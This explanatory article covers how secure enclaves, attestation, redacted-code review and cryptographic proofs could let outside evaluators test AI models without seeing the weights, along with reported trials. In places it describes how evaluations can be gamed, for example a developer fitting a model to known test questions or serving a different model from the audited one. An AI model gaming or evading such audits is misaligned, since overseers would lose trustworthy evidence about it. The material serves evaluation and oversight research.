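# Structured transparency for AI models: secure enclaves and retrieval-based partitioning between open and closed release

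## What is structured transparency, and why look for something between open and closed models?

Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that agreed parties learn only what was agreed. People did this long before the term existed. In a secret ballot, the public learns the count but not how anyone voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a suitcase without anyone opening it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses both examples in describing the general idea. The paper is mainly concerned with personal data, such as medical records, electricity meter readings and credit scores. In AI, the sensitive information is often the model itself, which its developer may want to keep secret and many others want to examine.

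### Weights, and the ways of releasing them

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training, the expensive stage, adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Running the finished model on a new prompt is called inference, and it takes only the weights, a fairly short program and enough hardware. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the model, copy it, and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights. A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls, and everyone else sends it requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly.

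Open-weight does not mean open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, and outsiders need both to rebuild the model from scratch. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

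*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. When a system is fully closed, outsiders may not even know it exists. The second level is staged release, as when OpenAI put out its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Hosted access, the third, lets people enter prompts and read the outputs, but little else. An API lets researchers do more, sometimes including fine-tuning, while the developer can still log users and cap their requests. Downloadable weights make research much easier but misuse much harder to track. A fully open release adds the data and the code. A release can easily become more open, but not more closed. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, and the weights leaked after twelve days.

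The choice between open and closed release now concerns models close to the best available. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

### What each choice costs

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Nvidia and two dozen other companies and organisations, argues that open weights let a university or start-up build on an advanced model without training one, keep control of its own data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. It adds that a wide community can study such a model and find its faults. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

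For critics, that concession is most of the problem. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune away a model's safeguards at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident, in ways that standard tests often miss. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, wrote in a company post that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and opposed a ban. But he doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He suggested that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to organise. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Both sides have commercial interests and disagree about how the risks and benefits balance, but neither disputes that a release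 cannot be undone.

Keeping the weights private avoids that finality, but the drawbacks fall largely on outsiders. The company alone decides what counts as misuse, and it can decide badly. According to The Indian Express's *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, when the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its servers in July 2026, a commercial model's guardrails blocked its work, and the investigators switched to a Chinese open-weight model. Access can also end suddenly, sometimes for reasons largely outside the company's control. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from supplying its two newest models to foreign nationals, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company, seeing no other way to comply, turned them off for everybody. Service returned about two weeks later, according to another Fortune report (2026).

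A closed developer may publish a safety framework and announce that its model passed, but Özcan and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot verify that the framework is in use or that it works. The Nvidia letter's signatories similarly complain that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Publishing a model's weights only partly takes power away from the company. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) cites Elizabeth Seger's observation that an open release is itself a major decision by a single actor, who decides on everyone's behalf that a model with harmful uses should be freely available.

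### How much an evaluator gets to see

Even in a closed arrangement, "access" can mean very different things. The usual terms come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Level of access | What the evaluator gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Test sets, attacks by trial and error |
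| Grey-box | Some internal workings, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model indirectly, without being able to copy the weights | Study of internal mechanisms, stronger attacks, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Everything inside the model, weights included | All of the above, and copying |
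| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, internal test results, technical help from the developer | Tracing a fault to the data or method behind it |

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on the first row because a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a small fraction, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the internals, an evaluator can search for failures more systematically, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has a dormant harmful ability. The last row of the table differs from the others because someone could have every weight and still not know what the company's own tests had found.

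Researchers differ on which kind of access includes fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say it requires at least de facto white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone whether an evaluator could fine-tune the model.

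In practice, evaluators often get the access described in the first row and little time to use it. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators also often cannot check what developers tell them. In one case, OpenAI told the independent evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to rely on that assurance.

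### From structured access to structured transparency

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the first systematic account of a middle way between open and closed release of AI models. It starts from a problem with releasing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either could not generate text or found substitute code online and could use the full model. Shevlane argued that when a technology has good and bad uses, no amount of disclosed information allows the good uses without also allowing the bad ones.

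Shevlane's solution treats a model as both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This is called structured access, and it needs two types of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what purposes. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's early service for GPT-3, which was limited to approved users and had a list of forbidden purposes.

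Shevlane wrote that structured transparency governs what people know about a system, while structured access governs what they can do with it. For anyone deciding whether to believe a developer, it matters more who controls the terms and who can check that they are kept. In structured access as companies usually practise it, the developer runs the server, sets the rules and can change them at any time. Users can only accept the terms or leave. Shevlane thought governments could instead regulate access, or an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who may use each one. But people would still have to trust whoever runs the server to do so honestly. In structured transparency, several parties can hold each other to the terms, and each can check that the others have kept them.

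Trask and colleagues identified three obstacles to any such arrangement. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can use it however they like. The bundling problem is that the fact somebody needs usually comes with others they don't. For example, a driver's licence shown to a barman to prove age also reveals a name and address. Giving everything to a trusted inspector avoids both problems but creates the recursive oversight problem, because the inspector now knows the most and somebody must oversee them. Bluemke and colleagues later added the edit problem, which is that a recipient cannot tell whether the sender changed the information before it arrived.

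Trask and colleagues set five requirements for addressing these obstacles, though not every case needs all five. They illustrated the requirements with a letter. Input privacy is like an envelope, which lets the postal service carry a message without reading it. Output privacy is like the writer leaving out anything that would let the recipient deduce more than intended. A signature provides input verification by showing where the contents came from, and a wax seal provides output verification by showing that nobody interfered along the way. Flow governance is control over who may change the arrangement, like a safe with a combination lock around the letter.

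### One test, five requirements

Suppose a government institute has written 500 questions to test whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and a company has a model that it wants to sell. The institute won't share its questions, because the company could train the model to do well on them and because the questions themselves may contain dangerous information. The company won't share its model's weights. If either side shared its secret, it would face the copy problem, because it could no longer control what the other side did with the copy. Giving both secrets to a consultant would create the same problem, since the consultant would then have copies of both.

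Input privacy would let both secrets enter one computation that neither side nor the machine's owner can read. Trask and colleagues list several ways to do this. Homomorphic encryption computes on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it requires a lot of computing power. Secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties, who must exchange a lot of data. A secure enclave relies instead on a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware.

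Output privacy concerns what the output reveals. If the only output is the number of dangerous answers out of 500, it carries at most about nine bits of information (log₂ 501 ≈ 8.97), far too little to reconstruct a model with billions of weights. A more detailed output reveals more. The full answers would give the company a good idea of the questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that the probabilities behind each word could let the institute work out details of the model's architecture.

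A test result is worthless if the company loaded a safer model than the one it sells. With input verification, the company publishes a cryptographic hash of the weights before the test. The hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. The institute can do the same for its questions, so that it cannot swap in harder ones afterwards. Matching hashes show only that two files are identical, so someone must also check the hash of the model serving customers to confirm that it is the one that passed.

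Output verification covers the calculation in between. The institute needs proof that the agreed grading program ran unaltered on the agreed weights and questions and produced the number the institute received. Otherwise, it might not notice if the company's computer reported 3 when the true count was 30.

The test also needs rules about who may run it again. A company that could repeat it freely could make small changes to the model, watch the score, and slowly fit the model to questions the company has never read, gaining up to nine more bits of information each time. Sensible flow governance would require both parties, and perhaps a regulator, to approve each run. Bluemke and colleagues suggest spreading control in this way for especially sensitive models.

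An ordinary API does badly by comparison. It keeps the weights from the institute, but the company can read the institute's questions, the institute cannot check which model answered them, and the company can change the arrangement at any time.

Structured transparency does not guarantee a good arrangement. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" because they enforce whatever information flow their designers choose, and those designers may want something quite different from what the public wants.

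### OpenMined's third choice

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comment on powerful AI models with widely available weights. One reply came from OpenMined, a non-profit foundation that works on access to non-public information. Trask and several of his co-authors were based there. *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, which reproduces part of OpenMined's reply, treats the dispute as a question of trust. The public must trust the developer of a closed model to tell use from misuse, but must trust everyone who might download an open one. The paper proposes a third option, in which a group of representative stakeholders makes that decision and technology enforces it.

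It made two proposals. In the first, a company loads its model into a secure enclave and shares control of it with others, such as a national regulator and an ethics committee, under an agreed voting rule. The weights stay secret, and the enclave runs only what the rule permits.

The second proposal addresses the problem that a model's useful and dangerous abilities come together. A retrieval model looks up text in a separate datastore while it composes an answer, so its weights need to hold less knowledge. OpenMined's example was RETRO, a DeepMind model one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3 that, by OpenMined's account, performed comparably. The developer can see which passages such a model retrieved, and can edit or replace the datastore without retraining the model. The developer could also publish the model but withhold part of the datastore, such as the biology text, if it feared that someone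 would use the model to make a weapon.

OpenMined thought secure enclaves and retrieval-based partitioning would work together, with a separate enclave and a separate group of stakeholders for each sensitive subject. Most of the pieces existed in 2024, some in pilots, but nobody had built the whole system. OpenMined estimated that, with proper investment, both could be ready for use at scale in two to three years (2026 or 2027).

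## How does a secure enclave let two parties test a model without trusting each other?

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, hides its contents from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary rented server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. They can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. Either would ruin the test described earlier, in which a government institute has 500 secret questions and a company has a secret model. An enclave encrypts its data so the operator cannot read it. It also produces an attestation, a signed record of its software that shows which program is running.

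Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and had little memory. Newer designs, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This gives a language model much more memory, as Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues explain in *Attestable Audits* (2025).

### Keys, hashes and signatures

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers to sign data, and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The manufacturer publishes certificates confirming that each public key belongs to a genuine chip. A valid signature therefore shows that the data came from a genuine chip, as long as the secrets have not leaked and the manufacturer has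 kept its own certification keys secure.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software can read this key, so a cloud company's technician who removed the memory would find only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The hardware disables debugging tools, which someone could otherwise use to watch or alter the program as it runs, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs.

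Encryption doesn't protect against a malicious program inside the enclave, because the program works on unencrypted data and could send the institute's questions to the company. Both parties therefore need to know what software is running. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing it control. The layers include the firmware, the core of the operating system and finally the application. The chip collects these hashes, called measurements, in an attestation report and signs it. Neither the cloud company nor the person renting the enclave can forge that signature.

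A dishonest company could still run the agreed software once, save the signed report, and send it to the institute later from a machine running something else. To prevent this, the institute first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and accepts only a report that includes it. The company could also pass on a fresh report from a real enclave while the institute's connection actually ends at another machine. The enclave therefore creates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The institute uses that key to set up its encrypted connection, so only the enclave that produced the report can read what the institute sends.

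The institute cannot tell from a matching hash what the software does. It can read the published source code, but the enclave runs a compiled version. Ordinary build tools often add details such as the date, so two people who compile the same code can get different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets a file that is identical bit for bit and has the same hash. The institute can compile the code itself or ask somebody it trusts to do so. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substituted program.

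Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including the final packaging of the enclave. Otherwise, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, whoever controls the build could add a function that leaks the other side's data. The build tools can also be a weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that some enclave developers got their tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have tampered with them.

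Each party sends its data only after every hash in the report matches the value it expected. A company can automate this check for its weights by keeping them encrypted in ordinary storage and leaving the decryption key with a key management service, which releases the key only to an enclave with the right report. But if the service runs in the company's own cloud account, someone who took over that account could change the rules and give themselves the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that for models whose theft would be most dangerous, the research organisation RAND recommends generating the key inside an enclave and never letting it leave.

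### What the parties still have to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for these guarantees to hold. A flaw in any part of it could expose the data, so designers try to keep it small. For example, they remove remote login, because an administrator who could log in could change the program after the chip had signed the report. They also disable the keyboard and screen, and restrict the messages that applications can send out.

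The lowest layers, the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security unit, are a problem because they are closed source and nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that this requires little extra trust, since attestation already relies on the same manufacturer's keys. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot give one customer a special version. The signing key depends on the firmware's security version, so a user can refuse a chip with outdated firmware.

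On their account, a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. This assumes that the chip has no flaw an attacker could exploit alone, and Schnabl and colleagues list several such attacks. With an enclave, the institute therefore no longer has to trust the company it is testing, but it does have to trust a chip maker, which probably has much less interest in the result.

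### Extending the enclave to the GPU

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory, so an enclave on the main processor does not automatically protect them. The safest solution is a GPU with its own memory protection, encryption and attestation. The main processor can then pass encrypted data to the GPU, or an enclave on the main processor can decrypt the data, process it, and encrypt it again for the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a way to use an ordinary GPU by letting only the enclave communicate with it. They call this "not airtight" because the data is unencrypted as it travels between the enclave and the GPU.

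Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, paired it with an AMD processor to build a private chat service. The program that serves the model runs in the processor's enclave, where it handles the text and sends instructions to the GPU. The system encrypts everything that passes between the two chips. Before sending a message, the user's computer requests attestations from both chips, since a genuine processor could otherwise pass data to an unprotected GPU. Encrypting each transfer takes time, but the calculations on the GPU run as fast as usual, so the slowdown is small for large models.

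Their demonstration also shows why the hardware alone is not enough. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in a virtual machine with closed-source code, so users still had to trust Microsoft. Biderman and colleagues say a complete version would need code that users could inspect or a system they supplied themselves.

The biggest models need many GPUs at once, so the connections between the GPUs need protection as well. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology. Trask and colleagues, who used a single H100, name clusters of protected GPUs as their next step.

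### Two users of one enclave

The enclave described so far protects a customer from a cloud company, but the institute and the AI company need protection from each other. If the AI company wrote the program inside the enclave, the program could send the institute's questions back to the company, and the memory encryption would help hide the theft.

Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic problem in cryptography. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither wants to reveal a bank balance. One starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts a number from each, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the source code and check that its hash matches the one in the enclave's report before sending their balances. Either can start the enclave, because whoever does so cannot see inside it and cannot change the program without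 changing the hash.

The millionaires are safe because both have approved the program, including what it outputs, but they also have to limit how often they use it. Otherwise, one of them could repeat the comparison with invented balances, each time halving the range in which the other's fortune could lie. Thirty rounds would find any fortune up to a billion dollars to the nearest dollar (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). The program deletes both numbers after each run, so the other millionaire can prevent this by refusing to send their balance again.

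### When the code is secret too

The millionaires can read the whole program, but an AI company and an evaluator often cannot. The company has to supply its inference code, which may reveal how the model is built. The evaluator's grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Each side would have to approve code that it has not seen and that could leak its own secrets.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic would keep secrets out of the enclave's program. Everyone could inspect a general-purpose program that loads models, and the details of the company's model would arrive encrypted along with its weights. Schnabl and colleagues run untrusted code in a sandbox, a restricted space within the enclave, so that it cannot interfere with the rest of the software.

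Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Their idea relies on programs being made of functions, which are made of smaller functions, down to operations as simple as adding two lists of numbers. These operations are not trade secrets, since public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX contain the ones that language models need. It is also fairly easy to tell which of them only calculate and which can communicate with a network.

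The parties therefore agree on an allow-list of functions, which excludes any that send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere it could leak from. The company may then hide any lines of its code that call only functions on the list. The institute reads the rest, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden lines follow the rule. The hidden lines can do calculations with the institute's questions but cannot send them anywhere. The institute can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

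The result can still leak information from the enclave, so the parties also need to restrict its form. If the institute's hidden code could output any text as the result, it could include some of the model's weights. Limiting the result to a single count out of 500 leaves almost no room for copied weights.

An allow-list also gives no evidence that the company is testing the model it sells, because hidden lines of code could make the tested model more cautious using only permitted arithmetic. The institute still has to compare hashes of both the code and the weights with those of the public service.

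It is also hard to write a commercial model's code entirely with public functions. In the November 2026 trial, Google judged this too much work for its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), agreed to go ahead although it could not fully check the code.

### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

Trask and colleagues combine these parts in a procedure that uses PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for working with data that the user cannot see. The institute and the company would follow it in these steps.

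1. The company gathers its weights and inference code, and the institute gathers its questions and grading code. Both confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents a GPU enclave and starts it with suitable system software and PySyft. Hosting the enclave gives that party one extra power, which is to switch it off.
3. Each party separately asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software, to check that it is running what they expect.
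4. If the model and the test have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its own part for the other to download and practise with. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real data and code, with any secret lines blacked out. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, along with confirmation from syft-restrict that the hidden lines call only permitted functions. It reviews the code and sends its approval to the enclave.
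7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

The parties then shut the enclave down. The mock versions in the fourth step are useful because neither side can inspect the real versions to fix a fault. For example, a program that expects answers in the wrong format would fail inside the enclave, where its author could not easily see why.

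People make the most important decisions, which come in the sixth step. PySyft can stop unapproved code from running, but it cannot determine for the company whether a proposed result reveals too much. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than hardware speed does.

### Attestable Audits: linking the test to the model in use

The procedure above produces a trustworthy score for the model in the enclave, but a member of the public who later uses the company's service may wonder whether the same model is answering. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a protocol called Attestable Audits to answer that question.

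M stands for the full model, AC for the audit code, AD for the audit's data and R for the result. M<sub>q</sub> is a quantized copy of the model, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A stands for an attestation, and the arrow in its subscript points from the input to the output. For example, A<sub>M→M<sub>q</sub></sub> is evidence that an enclave made M<sub>q</sub> from M. The attestations go into a transparency log, L, which anyone can consult.

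| Stage | What the enclave hashes | What the hardware signs, besides the software measurements | What goes into the public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | M and M<sub>q</sub> | Both hashes | A<sub>M→M<sub>q</sub></sub> |
| Audit | M<sub>q</sub>, and AC together with AD | Both hashes | R and A<sub>M<sub>q</sub>,AC+AD→R</sub> |
| Inference | M | The hash of M, the user's prompt p, the answer x and the result R | Nothing from the conversation; the user receives A<sub>M,p→x,R</sub> privately |

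At the start of every stage, a new enclave boots from a published software image and creates a public key, pk, and a secret key, sk. It then produces the attestation A = ({pk}, PCR, σ), where PCR is the set of platform configuration registers, which hold measurements of the software, and σ is the hardware's signature over pk and the PCR values. Before sending data, a sender compares the PCR values with those of the published image and checks σ with the hardware vendor's public key. The sender then uses pk to agree on a fresh encryption key that only the enclave can recover.

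Before the audit, the auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and data. The company sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted code and data. The enclave decrypts them, runs the code on the model in a sandbox, and obtains a single overall result. It then publishes the result and the attestation, and shuts down. The public log does not contain the weights or the questions.

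Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation ties the result, R, to the model and the audit. In their pseudocode, however, the hardware signs only the hashes of the model and the audit, and the enclave publishes R separately. If the protocol runs as written, someone who controls the connection could replace a bad score with a good one without invalidating the attestation. Adding R to the signed data would fix this.

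When the company later offers the model to the public, it has to run it in an enclave again. This enclave downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own first attestation. It then computes the hash of the model the company loads and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the attestations. The user checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts a prompt for the enclave. The answer comes back with a new signed record that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. The user can compare this record with the public log and keep it. If the model gives a dangerous answer despite a good audit score, the user can use the record to show a regulator what the audited model produced.

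The check covers only what happens in such an enclave, so people who use the same model through an ordinary server get no evidence from it. Any change to the weights also changes the model's hash, so even a small update needs a new audit. If the company audits the smaller, quantized copy M<sub>q</sub> but then serves the full model M, the score applies only to the copy. Users have to assume that the two behave alike, although quantization can change a model's answers.

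The user cannot read AC or AD either. A matching hash shows that the approved audit was run on the model, but the user has to rely on the auditor and the regulator to judge whether the audit was any good.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the protocol on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which manufacturer's attestation to trust. This makes results harder to fake, but it also makes the weights and questions more likely to leak, because breaking any one enclave would expose them.

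### Doing without trusted hardware

Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can hide both the questions and the weights without relying on a chip maker, but both are extremely slow. Most such systems also assume that everyone follows the protocol, so they would not by themselves stop the company from substituting a safer model. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use one or both methods. The largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token, which is a word or part of a word) to run with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. For a model with 70 billion, they project between 115 seconds and several hours per token, or roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times the usual time. Even at the fastest projected rate, producing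 500 answers of 200 tokens each, one after another, would take 133 days. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a complete model with 8 billion weights under homomorphic encryption on one H100 GPU, but with an input of only 128 tokens. Enclaves typically add less than 7% overhead, according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

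Zero-knowledge proofs serve a different purpose, which is to show that particular weights produced a given answer without revealing those weights. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the weights, then proves mathematically that they produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, but the company still runs the model itself, so it can read the institute's questions. Generating proofs has quickly become faster. *DiFR* (2025) cited a method that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. This still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,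 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of text and hides the weights but not the model's architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). An independent system, described in Solberg's *Sable* (2026), handles up to 16,384 tokens at 41 to 50 times the normal computing time. But it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

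Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, but companies normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions can give different answers, in which case an honest company may be unable to produce a proof. Song proposes checking random samples of the calculations the company actually ran, with a margin for rounding. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass the check.

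## What have trials of enclave evaluation shown?

The first known attempt to evaluate an AI model in a GPU enclave shared by two organisations took place in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues largely assumed that the chips could keep data confidential. They wanted to find out whether two organisations with different ideas about what needed protection could agree on a computation and run it together.

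### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined organised the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). To avoid putting real secrets at risk, the trial used OpenAI's GPT-2, a public model then five years old, in place of one of Anthropic's private models. It used five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential test. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

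Anthropic and the institute followed an early version of the procedure described above, including the mock files and approval by both sides. Each kept its real file on its own server until the enclave fetched it. The researcher who wrote the test code also submitted rules for how and when the code could use the real files, and only the researcher received the result.

With everyone on the same call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or 4.2%. People spent the rest of the time preparing the test together and approving it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a much looser figure for the run itself, "under two hours".

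The 4.2% comes from a test of only five questions, which uses little of an H100's capacity. The machines' share of the time would grow with a longer test or a larger model. The 28 minutes also exclude setting up the servers and getting permission to take part. Trask and colleagues had listed the time each organisation needed to collect its approvals as something to assess, but they published no figure for it.

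The trial also left some information unprotected. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, according to Beers and Toner, and the researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture. Exposing the architecture was harmless with a public model, but a company with a secret one would have needed to hide it, for example with the redaction method described earlier. Participants also complained about the amount of technical detail and wanted something closer to the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

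Before the 2024 trial, OpenMined had helped outsiders study a company's data without seeing it. Beers and Toner report that in 2023 researchers used its software to examine the recommendation system of Dailymotion, a French video platform. The researchers wrote their code using mock data, and after Dailymotion approved it, the code ran on the real data on a secure server. They found that the system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But they had no secrets of their own to protect and could study only data that Dailymotion already had. The enclave in the 2024 trial let the evaluator choose new inputs for the model and keep them hidden from the model's owner.

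### What an enclave costs without a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues published the first detailed cost figures for their Attestable Audits protocol in 2025. Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on ordinary processors without a GPU. They compressed each weight to 4 bits to fit the model into the enclave's limited memory, then gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

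They also ran the same benchmarks without an enclave on three other set-ups. One had the same number of processor cores as the enclave, one cost the same to rent, and one used a GPU and a version of the model stored at 16 bits per weight.

| Set-up | Rent per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
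| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, 16-bit model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Per token, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one (5.80 ÷ 2.61), and about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12). Schnabl and colleagues give the enclave-to-GPU ratio as 21.7 in their introduction and conclusion, but that figure compares the four cores without an enclave to the GPU (2.61 ÷ 0.12), so it leaves out the cost of the enclave.

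Encryption accounts for little of the difference in cost. On four cores, the enclave produced tokens only about 10% more slowly than the unprotected machine. Its cost per token more than doubled, mainly because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent an eight-core machine to give the enclave four cores. Most of the remaining difference comes from running without a GPU.

The delay matters more than the price. An evaluator who needed 500 answers of 200 tokens each would pay only $5.80 but wait about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU. Commercial models are usually far larger than 8 billion weights, so testing them this way would be impractical.

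Nothing in the accuracy figures suggests that the enclave itself made the model worse. The three processor set-ups used the same compressed model, and with 500 questions, chance could easily explain the differences in their scores. The GPU version scored higher, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its greater precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. Formatting also affected the results: the enclave's score rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when they left out answers that their program could not interpret. Still, an auditor who tested only the compressed copy could underestimate what the full model can do, which would be a serious mistake in a test for dangerous knowledge.

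Schnabl and colleagues expected that a finished version with protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements on large GPUs suggest that this estimate was too high, at least for evaluators who only need the model's answers.

### Looking inside a large model

Some evaluators want to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses how outsiders could do this securely. Alejandro Tlaie, who works with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, later tried it in an enclave with Tinfoil, a company that provides the hardware and software for such tests. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website, describes the results. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the technology, but the reported measurements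 are not especially favorable to it.

The test ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Pour Demain examined the model with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The tool copies activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates in each layer as it produces an answer. Researchers can study activations for signs of something that the answer does not reveal.

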